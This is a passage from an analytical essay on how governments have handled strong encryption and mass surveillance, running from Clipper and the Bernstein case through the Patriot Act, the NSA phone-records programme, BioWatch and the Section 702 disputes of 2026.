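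One well-known system, RSA, works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. In a toy version, the primes 3 and 11 give the product 33. The user publishes 33 and a second number, 3, and keeps a third number, 7, private. To send the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The user raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private number, but real systems use products hundreds of digits long, which ordinary computers cannot factor in any practical time. Because this arithmetic is slow, programs usually use it only to agree on a temporary secret key, called a session key, and then use that key to scramble the conversation.

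In end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so even the company that carries the messages cannot read them. This protects drug smugglers as well as it protects a bank's customers or a dissident's contacts. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), argued that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and smugglers hide their communications. The police had a similar worry at home, that a judge might approve a wiretap on a suspect and officers would hear only noise. This was a reasonable fear about losing a targeted power, and people who opposed mass surveillance could share it.

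### Encryption as a munition

People could legally encrypt their messages within the United States. But the State Department classed encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence before selling encryption products abroad. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the same laws covered rocket launchers, and that even publishing a free encryption program on the internet required a licence.

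The department generally allowed exports of commercial encryption with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) such keys, and a powerful computer could try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key, the length in the government's own standard for unclassified data, takes 65,536 times as long to find by trial and error. A 128-bit key is far too long to find this way.

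The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. The industry complained that making separate products for Americans and foreigners was impractical, and Blaze thinks the threat of being refused a licence discouraged companies from building in strong encryption at all. In effect the government was using American software companies as a chokepoint for strong encryption, which could work only while foreigners had trouble getting it elsewhere. By the late 1990s foreign companies were selling it too.

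### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative chip that let the police decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to use it by agreeing to buy many of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced the chip, called Clipper, as a voluntary way to give law-abiding people private calls while preserving wiretaps.

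The system relied on key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a key with a third party. Every chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. Two agencies would each store one part of that key, and neither part was useful alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a court order would record the call, read the serial number from the block and ask both agencies for their parts. They could then combine the parts to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the conversation.

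In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's research laboratories, found that the chip's test for a genuine block was so weak that a patient user could get past it by trial and error and have strong encryption that the police could not open. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from the government's standards institute, replied that the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, and that a 28-minute delay made the trick impractical on the telephone. It added that people who wanted to avoid the police would probably just use a device without escrow. This was true, but it was a worse problem for the plan than the flaw, because a voluntary scheme would catch only criminals who chose a product that the police had publicly promised to open. Officials could have closed that gap by banning the alternatives. The White House said it was not proposing a ban, but it also declined to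 recognise a right to unbreakable encryption.

The split keys and court orders were safeguards against a single dishonest official, but they did less to address the other objections. A growing store of keys would attract spies and thieves, and the public had to trust a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected Clipper even if its technical problems had been solved. AT&T was the only company to produce a full product based on it.

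The government then tried to promote escrow through the export rules. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they agreed to develop, within two years, a way for authorities to recover the keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998.

### The constitutional challenge and the end of most controls

As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need an arms licence to export the program or a paper describing its method, although it later exempted the paper. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code for one another to read as well as for computers to run. It also objected that officials could refuse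 a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that applications referred to the President had no deadline, and that courts could not review the final decision.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He argued that most people want encryption code for what it makes a computer do, so sending it abroad is like exporting a machine. The rules allowed people to publish the same code in a printed book, which Nelson took as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. The exception for books also suggests that the controls were futile, since a foreign reader could type the code into a computer. Nelson was probably right about most users, but that does not justify a licensing system without firm deadlines or judicial review.

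The decision never became settled law. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government announced new rules before they did. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000), companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism. People who published source code freely could skip the review if they sent the government a copy or a web address. Some regulation remained, but the government had accepted that strong encryption would spread without the government holding the keys.

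### What acceptance has cost

For the first decade, accepting strong encryption seemed to hinder police very little. Blaze observed in 2011 that American police had encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest annual report, and that it had never prevented them from getting the evidence. Police have since encountered it far more often. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder counts 13 wiretaps that met encryption in the 2015 report and 398 in 2020, of which the police could not decipher 383. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 525 that met encryption, out of 1,735 authorised. Investigators failed to decipher 486 of the 525, or 28 per cent of all authorised wiretaps. The true share may be higher, because prosecutors had not filed reports on 329 of the authorised wiretaps.

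The FBI argues that such counts miss most of the problem. FBI official Amy Hess told a hearing that agents do not pursue a wiretap when they expect the suspect to use encryption (The Intercept, 2015). Authorised wiretaps fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Part of the latest fall came after the Drug Enforcement Administration cleared a backlog of cases. The counts also do not record whether an investigation failed, and the police may have solved the case another way.

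The FBI's best-known figure for devices it could not open was badly wrong. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said that agents had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous financial year despite having legal authority, according to the ABA Journal. He used the number to argue for new ways around encryption. Four months later the FBI admitted that programming errors had caused "significant over-counting" (The Washington Times, 2018). *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases* (Meyer, 2018) puts the real number between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the lower figure is a substantial loss to investigators, because each phone might have held evidence of a serious crime. But the public had debated the issue for months using a number about four to eight times too large.

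Other sources of evidence have partly made up for the loss. Blaze points out that a readable copy of a message, or the key to it, usually exists on some computer that investigators can search or break into. After the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI sued Apple to make it help open the attacker's iPhone, and then found an outside company that could open it. Encryption also does not hide who called whom, and American agencies collected call records in bulk after 2001. But a call record may show that two suspects spoke without showing what they planned, and a small police force may not be able to afford the tools for opening a phone.

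### Intruders in the wiretap systems

Since 1994 American law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China, had broken into many of these companies. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement (2024) that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered police requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the Americans suspected.

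Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes an FBI official who said that at two companies the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap systems. The campaign reached about 80 companies in the United States and abroad, in large part because of poor general security. The case is still good evidence for the old objection to escrow, because access built for the police became valuable to anyone who broke in. ASIS International reports that federal officials afterwards recommended that Americans use encrypted communications.

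Kurzweil treated the dispute over police "trap doors" as one between surveillance and privacy. The Salt Typhoon hacks showed that it is also a conflict between two kinds of security, because encryption that obstructs police wiretaps also obstructs foreign spies.

Unlike biological weapons and mirror life, encryption protects people from surveillance. A government may have to watch people to enforce a ban on a germ, but restricting encryption makes people easier to watch even if the government never catches anyone breaking the rule. In the Bernstein case, the majority wrote that secure encryption might let people "reclaim some portion of the privacy" they had lost to electronic communication. Accepting encryption does make other bans harder to enforce, because people planning to make a forbidden weapon can use it to hide their messages. This is less of a problem than it might be because, as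 Blaze argues, encryption is very effective against intercepting everyone's messages but does much less to stop a determined investigation of one person.

### The British order to Apple

Apple normally keeps keys to its customers' online backups, so it can restore lost data and answer a warrant. Customers who turn on its optional Advanced Data Protection hold the only keys. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* reports that the British government secretly ordered Apple in late 2024 to provide access to data protected in this way. Unlike the public and voluntary Clipper program, this was a compulsory order, called a technical capability notice, to maintain the means to help investigators. A judicial commissioner must approve such a notice, and the authorities still need separate legal permission to obtain anyone's data.

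Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* notes that without it Apple holds the keys to customers' photographs, notes and device backups, and can hand them over in response to a valid legal request. iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted, and Apple says it has never built a backdoor. But the government has obtained part of what it wanted, leaving British customers whom nobody suspects of anything, and who would have used the stronger protection, less secure.

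The first order would also have affected Americans, and the British government withdrew it after Washington objected. Singh writes in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that the government then issued another order covering only users in Britain. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says such powers are necessary against terrorism and child abuse and have strict safeguards. Apple brought a new legal challenge in July 2026.

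On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance, confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The government had refused to confirm this for almost two years, according to Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful. A final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*, and the feature remains unavailable in Britain.

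### The European proposal to scan private messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that an independent authority could have ordered a messaging company to scan its users' messages for up to 24 months to find abuse images, or for up to 12 months to find signs of an adult grooming a child. The orders could have covered end-to-end encrypted services. A company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages in transit, so software on the user's phone would have had to check them before encrypting them. The encryption would have stayed intact, but users would have lost much of the privacy it gave them.

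Supporters of scanning want companies to find evidence that can help the police rescue children and prosecute abusers. But scanning means checking the messages of millions of people who are suspected of nothing, and The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?* (2026) reports that experts concluded the error rates would be "unacceptably high". A program that checked a billion messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would flag 10,000 innocent messages daily. The error rate depends heavily on what the program has to look for, because recognising a copy of a known image is much easier than judging a new photograph or a conversation.

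The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning. In October 2025 Denmark, which was then leading the talks among member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning. A temporary rule from 2021 that let companies scan voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026 after Parliament refused to extend it. In July, 314 members voted to reject its revival and 276 to keep it, but rejection needed 361 votes, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*. Companies may now scan messages again until April 2028, except those that are end-to-end encrypted. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, they also may not check those messages on the user's device before encryption.

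Talks on a permanent law continue. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round ended in late September without agreement on private messages. By late November, negotiators had provisionally left out encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They had not agreed whether companies could look for new images and grooming, or whether scanning should require a specific target and a judge's approval. The next round is due on 8 December. Requiring both a target and a judge's approval would make scanning resemble an ordinary wiretap, but many governments have said that narrower scanning would be ineffective because it would miss abusers the police do not already suspect.

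## American surveillance after 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters

On 11 September 2001 nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, and American officials also began looking for ways to find attackers whom nobody yet suspected. A week later somebody began mailing letters from New Jersey that contained anthrax spores, first to news organisations and then to two senators. According to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The attacker had used a germ and may have acted alone, which was close to what Joy had feared eighteen months earlier.

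### The Patriot Act

The Justice Department, under Attorney General John Ashcroft, drafted a bill within about a week of the hijackings. The House Judiciary Committee rewrote it, added some limits and approved it on 3 October by 36 votes to none. On 12 October House leaders replaced the committee's text with one much closer to what the administration wanted, and the House passed it the same day. Three days later an aide to Senator Tom Daschle opened one of the anthrax letters, and the House soon closed its offices for testing. Many members were still shut out of their offices on 24 October, when the House approved the final version by 357 votes to 66. The Senate then passed it by 98 to 1, and President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act on 26 October, 45 days after the hijackings.

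In *Post-Democracy*, Rorty (2004) complained that the White House had "rammed" the Act through Congress. A reader replied that large majorities of both parties had voted for it, and a second reader answered that members had no chance to read the substituted text. The large majorities are therefore weak evidence that Congress had weighed the details.

The USA PATRIOT Act let criminal investigators and intelligence agencies share information more freely. It also let investigators search a home and tell the owner later. In intelligence cases, a single wiretap order could follow a suspect from one telephone to another. The FBI could already demand some customer records from banks and telephone companies by national security letter, which does not require a judge's approval. Before the Act, the FBI needed specific facts linking the customer to a foreign power. Now it had to show only that the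 records were relevant to a terrorism or espionage inquiry. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order any business to hand over "any tangible things" for such an inquiry.

The Act also made it a crime to possess a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify. This applied the test in the Biological Weapons Convention to individuals, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the owner meant to make a weapon.

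Most of these powers applied to a particular suspect or investigation, and some were sensible responses to earlier failures. For instance, the FBI and the CIA had failed to share what they knew about two of the hijackers. The largest surveillance programme of the period began in secret and did not use the Act as its legal basis until 2006.

### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness began in early 2002 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, directed the program. He reasoned that people planning an attack have to rent rooms, buy tickets, move money and make calls, and that these transactions leave a pattern. His office funded software to look for such patterns across government and commercial databases, potentially including travel, financial and medical records. Analysts would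 have searched records about everybody to find suspects, instead of starting with a suspect as detectives usually do.

The office also funded research on hiding people's names from analysts until the analysts had grounds to see them. This did little to reassure the public. A jury had convicted Poindexter of misleading Congress, although an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the office's seal showed an eye on top of a pyramid overlooking the globe. Newspapers began covering the project in November 2002, and early in 2003 Congress restricted its use on Americans and demanded a report. That July two senators revealed that the office was also planning an online market in which traders could bet on events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. Poindexter resigned, and in September Congress cut off the office's funding and closed it.

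Congress let a few of the office's projects continue, including one that searched health data for early signs of a germ attack. In a classified annex, it also allowed some of the office's software to be used for foreign intelligence. Reporters later traced several components to the NSA.

Nobody learned whether the full system would have worked. Joy had said in 2003 that such schemes do not work, and there was good technical reason to doubt this one, because terrorist attacks are so rare that programmers had few examples of the pattern they were looking for. Congress could stop the project fairly easily because it was still research and its existence was public. By then the NSA was already collecting telephone records, and most members of Congress did not know about it.

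### How the NSA collected and searched phone records

The NSA started collecting telephone records in bulk in late 2001 on the President's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's applications in secret, began ordering companies to supply the records under Section 215. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with members from both parties, then examined the programme using classified files, and its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how it worked.

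Some telephone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Each record typically gave the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out.

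This rule gave people limited protection because a search could extend three steps from a suspicious number. If each person had been in contact with 100 others and no contacts overlapped, one suspicious number would lead to 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. President Barack Obama limited searches to two steps in early 2014.

PCLOB concluded that the programme was illegal. Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain records relevant to an investigation, and the board reasoned that "relevant" would mean nothing if it covered every American's calls. The law also gave this power to the FBI, not the NSA. Two of the five members disagreed with the legal conclusion and with the majority's recommendation to end the programme.

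### What the phone records achieved

After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases to which their surveillance had contributed. Only 12 involved the phone records, and PCLOB studied all 12. In five, the records helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators from following false leads. In most of the others, the records duplicated what the FBI had learned by other means. The board did not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

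The strongest evidence for the programme was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA noticed that his phone number was indirectly linked to a Somali number it associated with the militant group Al Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old inquiry, and in 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to the group. None of them had planned an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found Moalin anyway, because his number already appeared in other investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the collection had been unlawful but let the convictions stand. It also remarked that officials' public statements about the collection's importance to the case did not match the classified record.

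Officials also argued that the programme could have helped prevent the attacks of 11 September. In early 2000 the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from. PCLOB replied that the agency knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for records of calls to that one number. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but failed to put him on a watchlist.

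The agencies argued more broadly that intelligence is cumulative and that a single tool rarely stops a plot on its own. They also compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The board accepted the first argument but found that the records had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country. It noted that the agencies had received no warning from them of three attempted attacks in 2009 and 2010, on the New York subway, an airliner and Times Square.

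The insurance argument has some merit, since seven years is a short time to judge protection against something as rare as the 2001 hijackings. But investigators could have had much of the same protection without bulk collection. If they know a suspicious number, telephone companies can search for calls to and from it without handing over everyone else's records.

PCLOB considered the harm to privacy serious, even though it found no evidence of deliberate abuse. A call to a suicide hotline or an HIV clinic reveals a good deal about the caller even if nobody records the conversation, and five years of call records can show a person's friendships, habits and beliefs. Journalists' sources and members of campaign groups might stop calling if they know the government keeps a list of calls.

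### The replacement programme

A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection. The next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended it. Under the new system telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a number approved by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

This did narrow the collection, but it still covered many people. According to FCW, a magazine about government technology, the NSA received more than 434 million records in 2018 by targeting 11 people. That figure includes duplicates, but PCLOB reported in 2020 that the 2018 records concerned more than 19 million different telephone numbers.

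Companies also repeatedly sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, and the agency could not reliably separate them from the rest. In 2018 it began deleting every record it had obtained since the new law took effect, and in early 2019 it shut the programme down. Two members of PCLOB put the cost at more than $100 million over three years. The board's 2020 report found that the programme had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One case led to nothing further, and the other led the FBI to open an investigation.

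The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the authority permanent. The director of national intelligence acknowledged that the NSA had stopped using the programme because of its cost, technical problems and limited value, but wanted to keep the authority in case technology or terrorists' habits changed.

### BioWatch

The anthrax letters also led to a new kind of monitoring, of air rather than people. In January 2003, Bush announced BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect a germ attack. According to GAO, the new Department of Homeland Security had samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days, using equipment that already monitored air for other purposes. By 2015 there were about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas.

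Each sampler draws air through a filter, which technicians take to a laboratory and test for genetic material from five types of dangerous germ. Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport up to four and testing up to eight, so a result can come 36 hours after the germs reach the sampler. Officials hope to give people antibiotics before they fall ill.

From 2003 to 2014 the system raised 149 alarms, about one a month. None was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. The department denied that these were false positives, since the samplers had detected something in the air, even if it was harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that federal disease experts called them false positives, and that harmless relatives of the germ that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, seem to have set off the tests.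 The department's description was technically defensible, but it did little to help city officials decide whether to hand out drugs. After years of such alarms, officials have good reason to wait for confirmation, but waiting delays the response that the system is supposed to speed up.

The auditors were equally worried that BioWatch might miss a real attack. The department told GAO that the system could detect any attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but it had never set the technical requirements needed to test that claim. Testers could not release live anthrax over a city, so the evidence came from computer models, tests in sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. The National Academies had concluded in 2011 that the government deployed the system too quickly to test it properly. They also found considerable uncertainty about how likely a large airborne attack was, compared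 with other forms of terrorism or natural disease.

BioWatch had cost about $1 billion by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012), and was costing nearly $87 million a year by 2015. A planned automated version would have cost another $3.1 billion in its first five years. According to National Academies workshop notes, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had approved this purchase in 2009 without the knowledge it needed to justify the investment. The department cancelled the automated version in April 2014. It later started another replacement, but paused it to reassess what the equipment could do (Defense Daily, *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*).

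A former official responsible for BioWatch defended it in The Hill, arguing that his office's quiet investments had saved lives and citing the local committees that run the programme in Seattle. Such joint planning may well help a city in other emergencies, but it does not require air samplers. The programme has outlasted the office that ran it. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security dispersed the office's staff and functions this year. In the spring, a federal grant notice, *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026), still offered $10 million for local operations.

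The samplers don't invade anyone's privacy, so the main objection to them is that the money could have done more elsewhere. They would also have helped little in 2001, because most are outdoors and the anthrax arrived in envelopes. A hospital doctor in Florida recognised the first case from a patient's spinal fluid.

### The anthrax investigation

The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist whom Ashcroft publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. Agents followed him for months but never charged him, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press.

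Meanwhile, scientists had identified the spores as the Ames strain, which a limited number of laboratories held, and had found several rare mutations in them. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain. Only eight had all four mutations it tested for, and it traced those samples to a single flask at Fort Detrick, the Army's biodefence centre. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher who had been helping the FBI with the case, was responsible for the flask. He had worked unusually late in his laboratory shortly before each mailing. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI named him as the sole attacker and closed the case in 2010.

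No jury tested this conclusion, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have dried so many spores at work without anyone noticing. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself prove where the spores came from. GAO later criticised the statistics behind the genetic tests. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on circumstantial evidence about his behaviour. It is much more certain that the spores came from a laboratory, because the Ames strain was rare elsewhere.

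Most of the new surveillance was poorly suited to preventing an attack like the anthrax letters, the worst germ attack in American history. If the FBI was right, a government biodefence scientist sent them. Searching telephone or travel records for terrorist patterns would probably not have found him, since he had no accomplices to call and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. Closer checks on people with access to the strain would have had a better chance, and would have affected only people who had chosen that work. The government did tighten those checks after 2001, but it also paid for a large expansion of biodefence research, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs. One case cannot show that insiders are always the greater danger, and Aum Shinrikyo's members were outsiders.

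### The plots credited to Section 702

Surveillance has a much better record where it began with a known foreign target. The secret programme of 2001 also intercepted the content of some international calls and emails without warrants. After the *New York Times* revealed this in 2005, Congress debated how to authorise it in law, and in 2008 added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance court approves general procedures once a year, and the government can then order American communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without a judge approving each target. The foreigners need not be suspected of a crime. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

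The success officials cite most often is the arrest of Najibullah Zazi. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed him, urgently asking for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Zazi, who lived near Denver, and agents followed him as he drove to New York to bomb the subway. He abandoned the plan after learning the authorities were watching him. PCLOB agreed that monitoring the emails had uncovered the plot. The bulk phone records added only one phone number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

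In a second case, the NSA was monitoring an extremist in Yemen and found a contact in Kansas City. The FBI then discovered a group discussing an attack on the New York Stock Exchange. Officials also presented this as a foiled plot, but the board said it was at a very early stage.

In a separate report in July 2014, the board judged the Section 702 programme valuable. It reviewed about fifty cases, most of them concerning other countries. In about thirty, information from Section 702 had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot, and in about twenty it had supported an existing investigation. The board's judgement deserves weight because it had seen the classified files on both programmes and had found almost no value in the phone records only months earlier.

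The cases do not show that the government needs to work without individual court orders. In most of them, the surveillance started with a particular person whom officials already had reason to connect with terrorism. A judge might have approved a request to monitor the courier whom Zazi emailed, for example. Supporters answer that preparing thousands of applications would be too slow, which is plausible with hundreds of thousands of targets. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) repeats the government's favourite statistic, that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. This is less informative than the cases, because it indicates heavy use by analysts but does not measure how often the material changes what anyone does.

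### Searching for Americans' messages

When a foreign target writes to an American, the NSA collects both sides of the exchange. The FBI can search part of this material for a named American without a warrant, so a programme aimed at foreigners has also become a source of information about people in the United States. According to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026), the surveillance court documented extensive misuse, including searches connected with racial-justice protests and the Capitol riot of January 2021. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Locke Step, cites a court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches, some of them for donors to a congressional campaign.

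The FBI tightened its rules, and Congress wrote many of them into law in 2024. Searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the real number may be much higher because the FBI did not track all its searches. Even if the official figures are incomplete, such a large fall suggests many of the earlier searches were unnecessary.

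Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it looks for an American's messages. In 2023 a three-member majority of the oversight board also recommended court approval, while two members dissented. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, argued in testimony quoted in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) that the government should not need fresh permission to use information it has already lawfully collected. But the government needed no warrant for the original collection because its target was a foreigner. If agents then use the material to investigate an American, no judge has considered whether they have a good reason.

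### Powers that lapsed and powers that remain

Congress had set sixteen sections of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The other two, the broad version of Section 215 and the power to keep wiretapping suspects who switch telephones, stayed temporary. Both lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, though investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before then. Delayed notice of searches, the wider use of national security letters and the freer sharing of information remain.

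In April 2024, a House amendment to add a warrant rule to Section 702 failed on a tie of 212 to 212. Congress renewed the programme for two years without the rule and, as Goitein complains, greatly widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. Two short extensions followed in April 2026. A longer deal seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking Trump's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, and some Republicans still wanted a warrant rule. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

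The surveillance continued after the lapse because the law lets existing court approvals remain in force until they expire. The court gave its latest one-year approval in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that it lasts until 17 March 2027. Before the lapse, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing these powers would "significantly impair U.S. security". In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse orders. Neither statement shows what would happen if collection stopped.

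Clayton, along with the attorney general and the head of the CIA, has asked Congress to act by 9 December. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil liberties groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Supporters are in a hurry because Democrats won both chambers in November. Jim Himes, a Democrat who favours the programme and is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee, expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702".

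If Congress passes nothing before the court's approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not realistically obtain orders for 350,000 people. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

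## Why surveillance comes first: the arguments of 2004 and the evidence

Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and by the end of that year the NSA was secretly collecting telephone records. In April 2004 three American writers argued that threatened democracies would tend to react this way. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, thought surveillance would fail against the weapons Joy had described. The philosopher Richard Rorty explained why officials would adopt it anyway, and Dale Carrico looked for a policy between banning dangerous technologies and leaving them alone. They had little evidence beyond recent events, but psychologists and political scientists have since collected much more. It fits Rorty's account of officials better than the common idea that frightened people ask for surveillance.

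### Lessig's class and the mousepox virus

In *Insanely Destructive Devices*, Lessig (2004) described a course he had built around Joy's essay with help from the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. Jurvetson opened the course with an Australian experiment in which researchers altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make a contagious contraceptive for pest control. Instead, the altered virus killed all ten mice in the experimental group and more than 60 per cent of vaccinated mice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. Smallpox, a related virus, typically kills about 30 per cent of the people it infects. Jurvetson asked the students how a society could protect itself from a pox that killed everyone, including vaccinated health workers.

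Lessig called the first reaction of some students "positively Soviet". They wanted the government to control science and review papers before publication. They thought it might also have to monitor communications generally, since they saw no other way to track down the enemy. They also suggested a national shield against viruses and a protective suit for every American.

The class soon decided that these measures were futile. Someone who needs only a small laboratory can hide it in Montana. A government that filtered all research would lose much important work and the freedom it was trying to protect. An engineered disease would spread before anyone could put on a protective suit.

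The mousepox experiment shows that suppressing a dangerous result can also suppress a useful warning. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government judged it safer to publish the paper, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. The result was also less alarming than Jurvetson's question implied, since Lessig acknowledged that nobody knew whether the same change would make smallpox deadlier.

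Lessig gave much less reason to think that watching communications would fail. Someone with a hidden laboratory may still write to a supplier or an adviser, as Najibullah Zazi wrote to an al-Qaeda courier. But the NSA was already monitoring that courier, so the case supports watching known suspects more than it supports the students' idea of watching everyone.

### Reducing the demand for destruction

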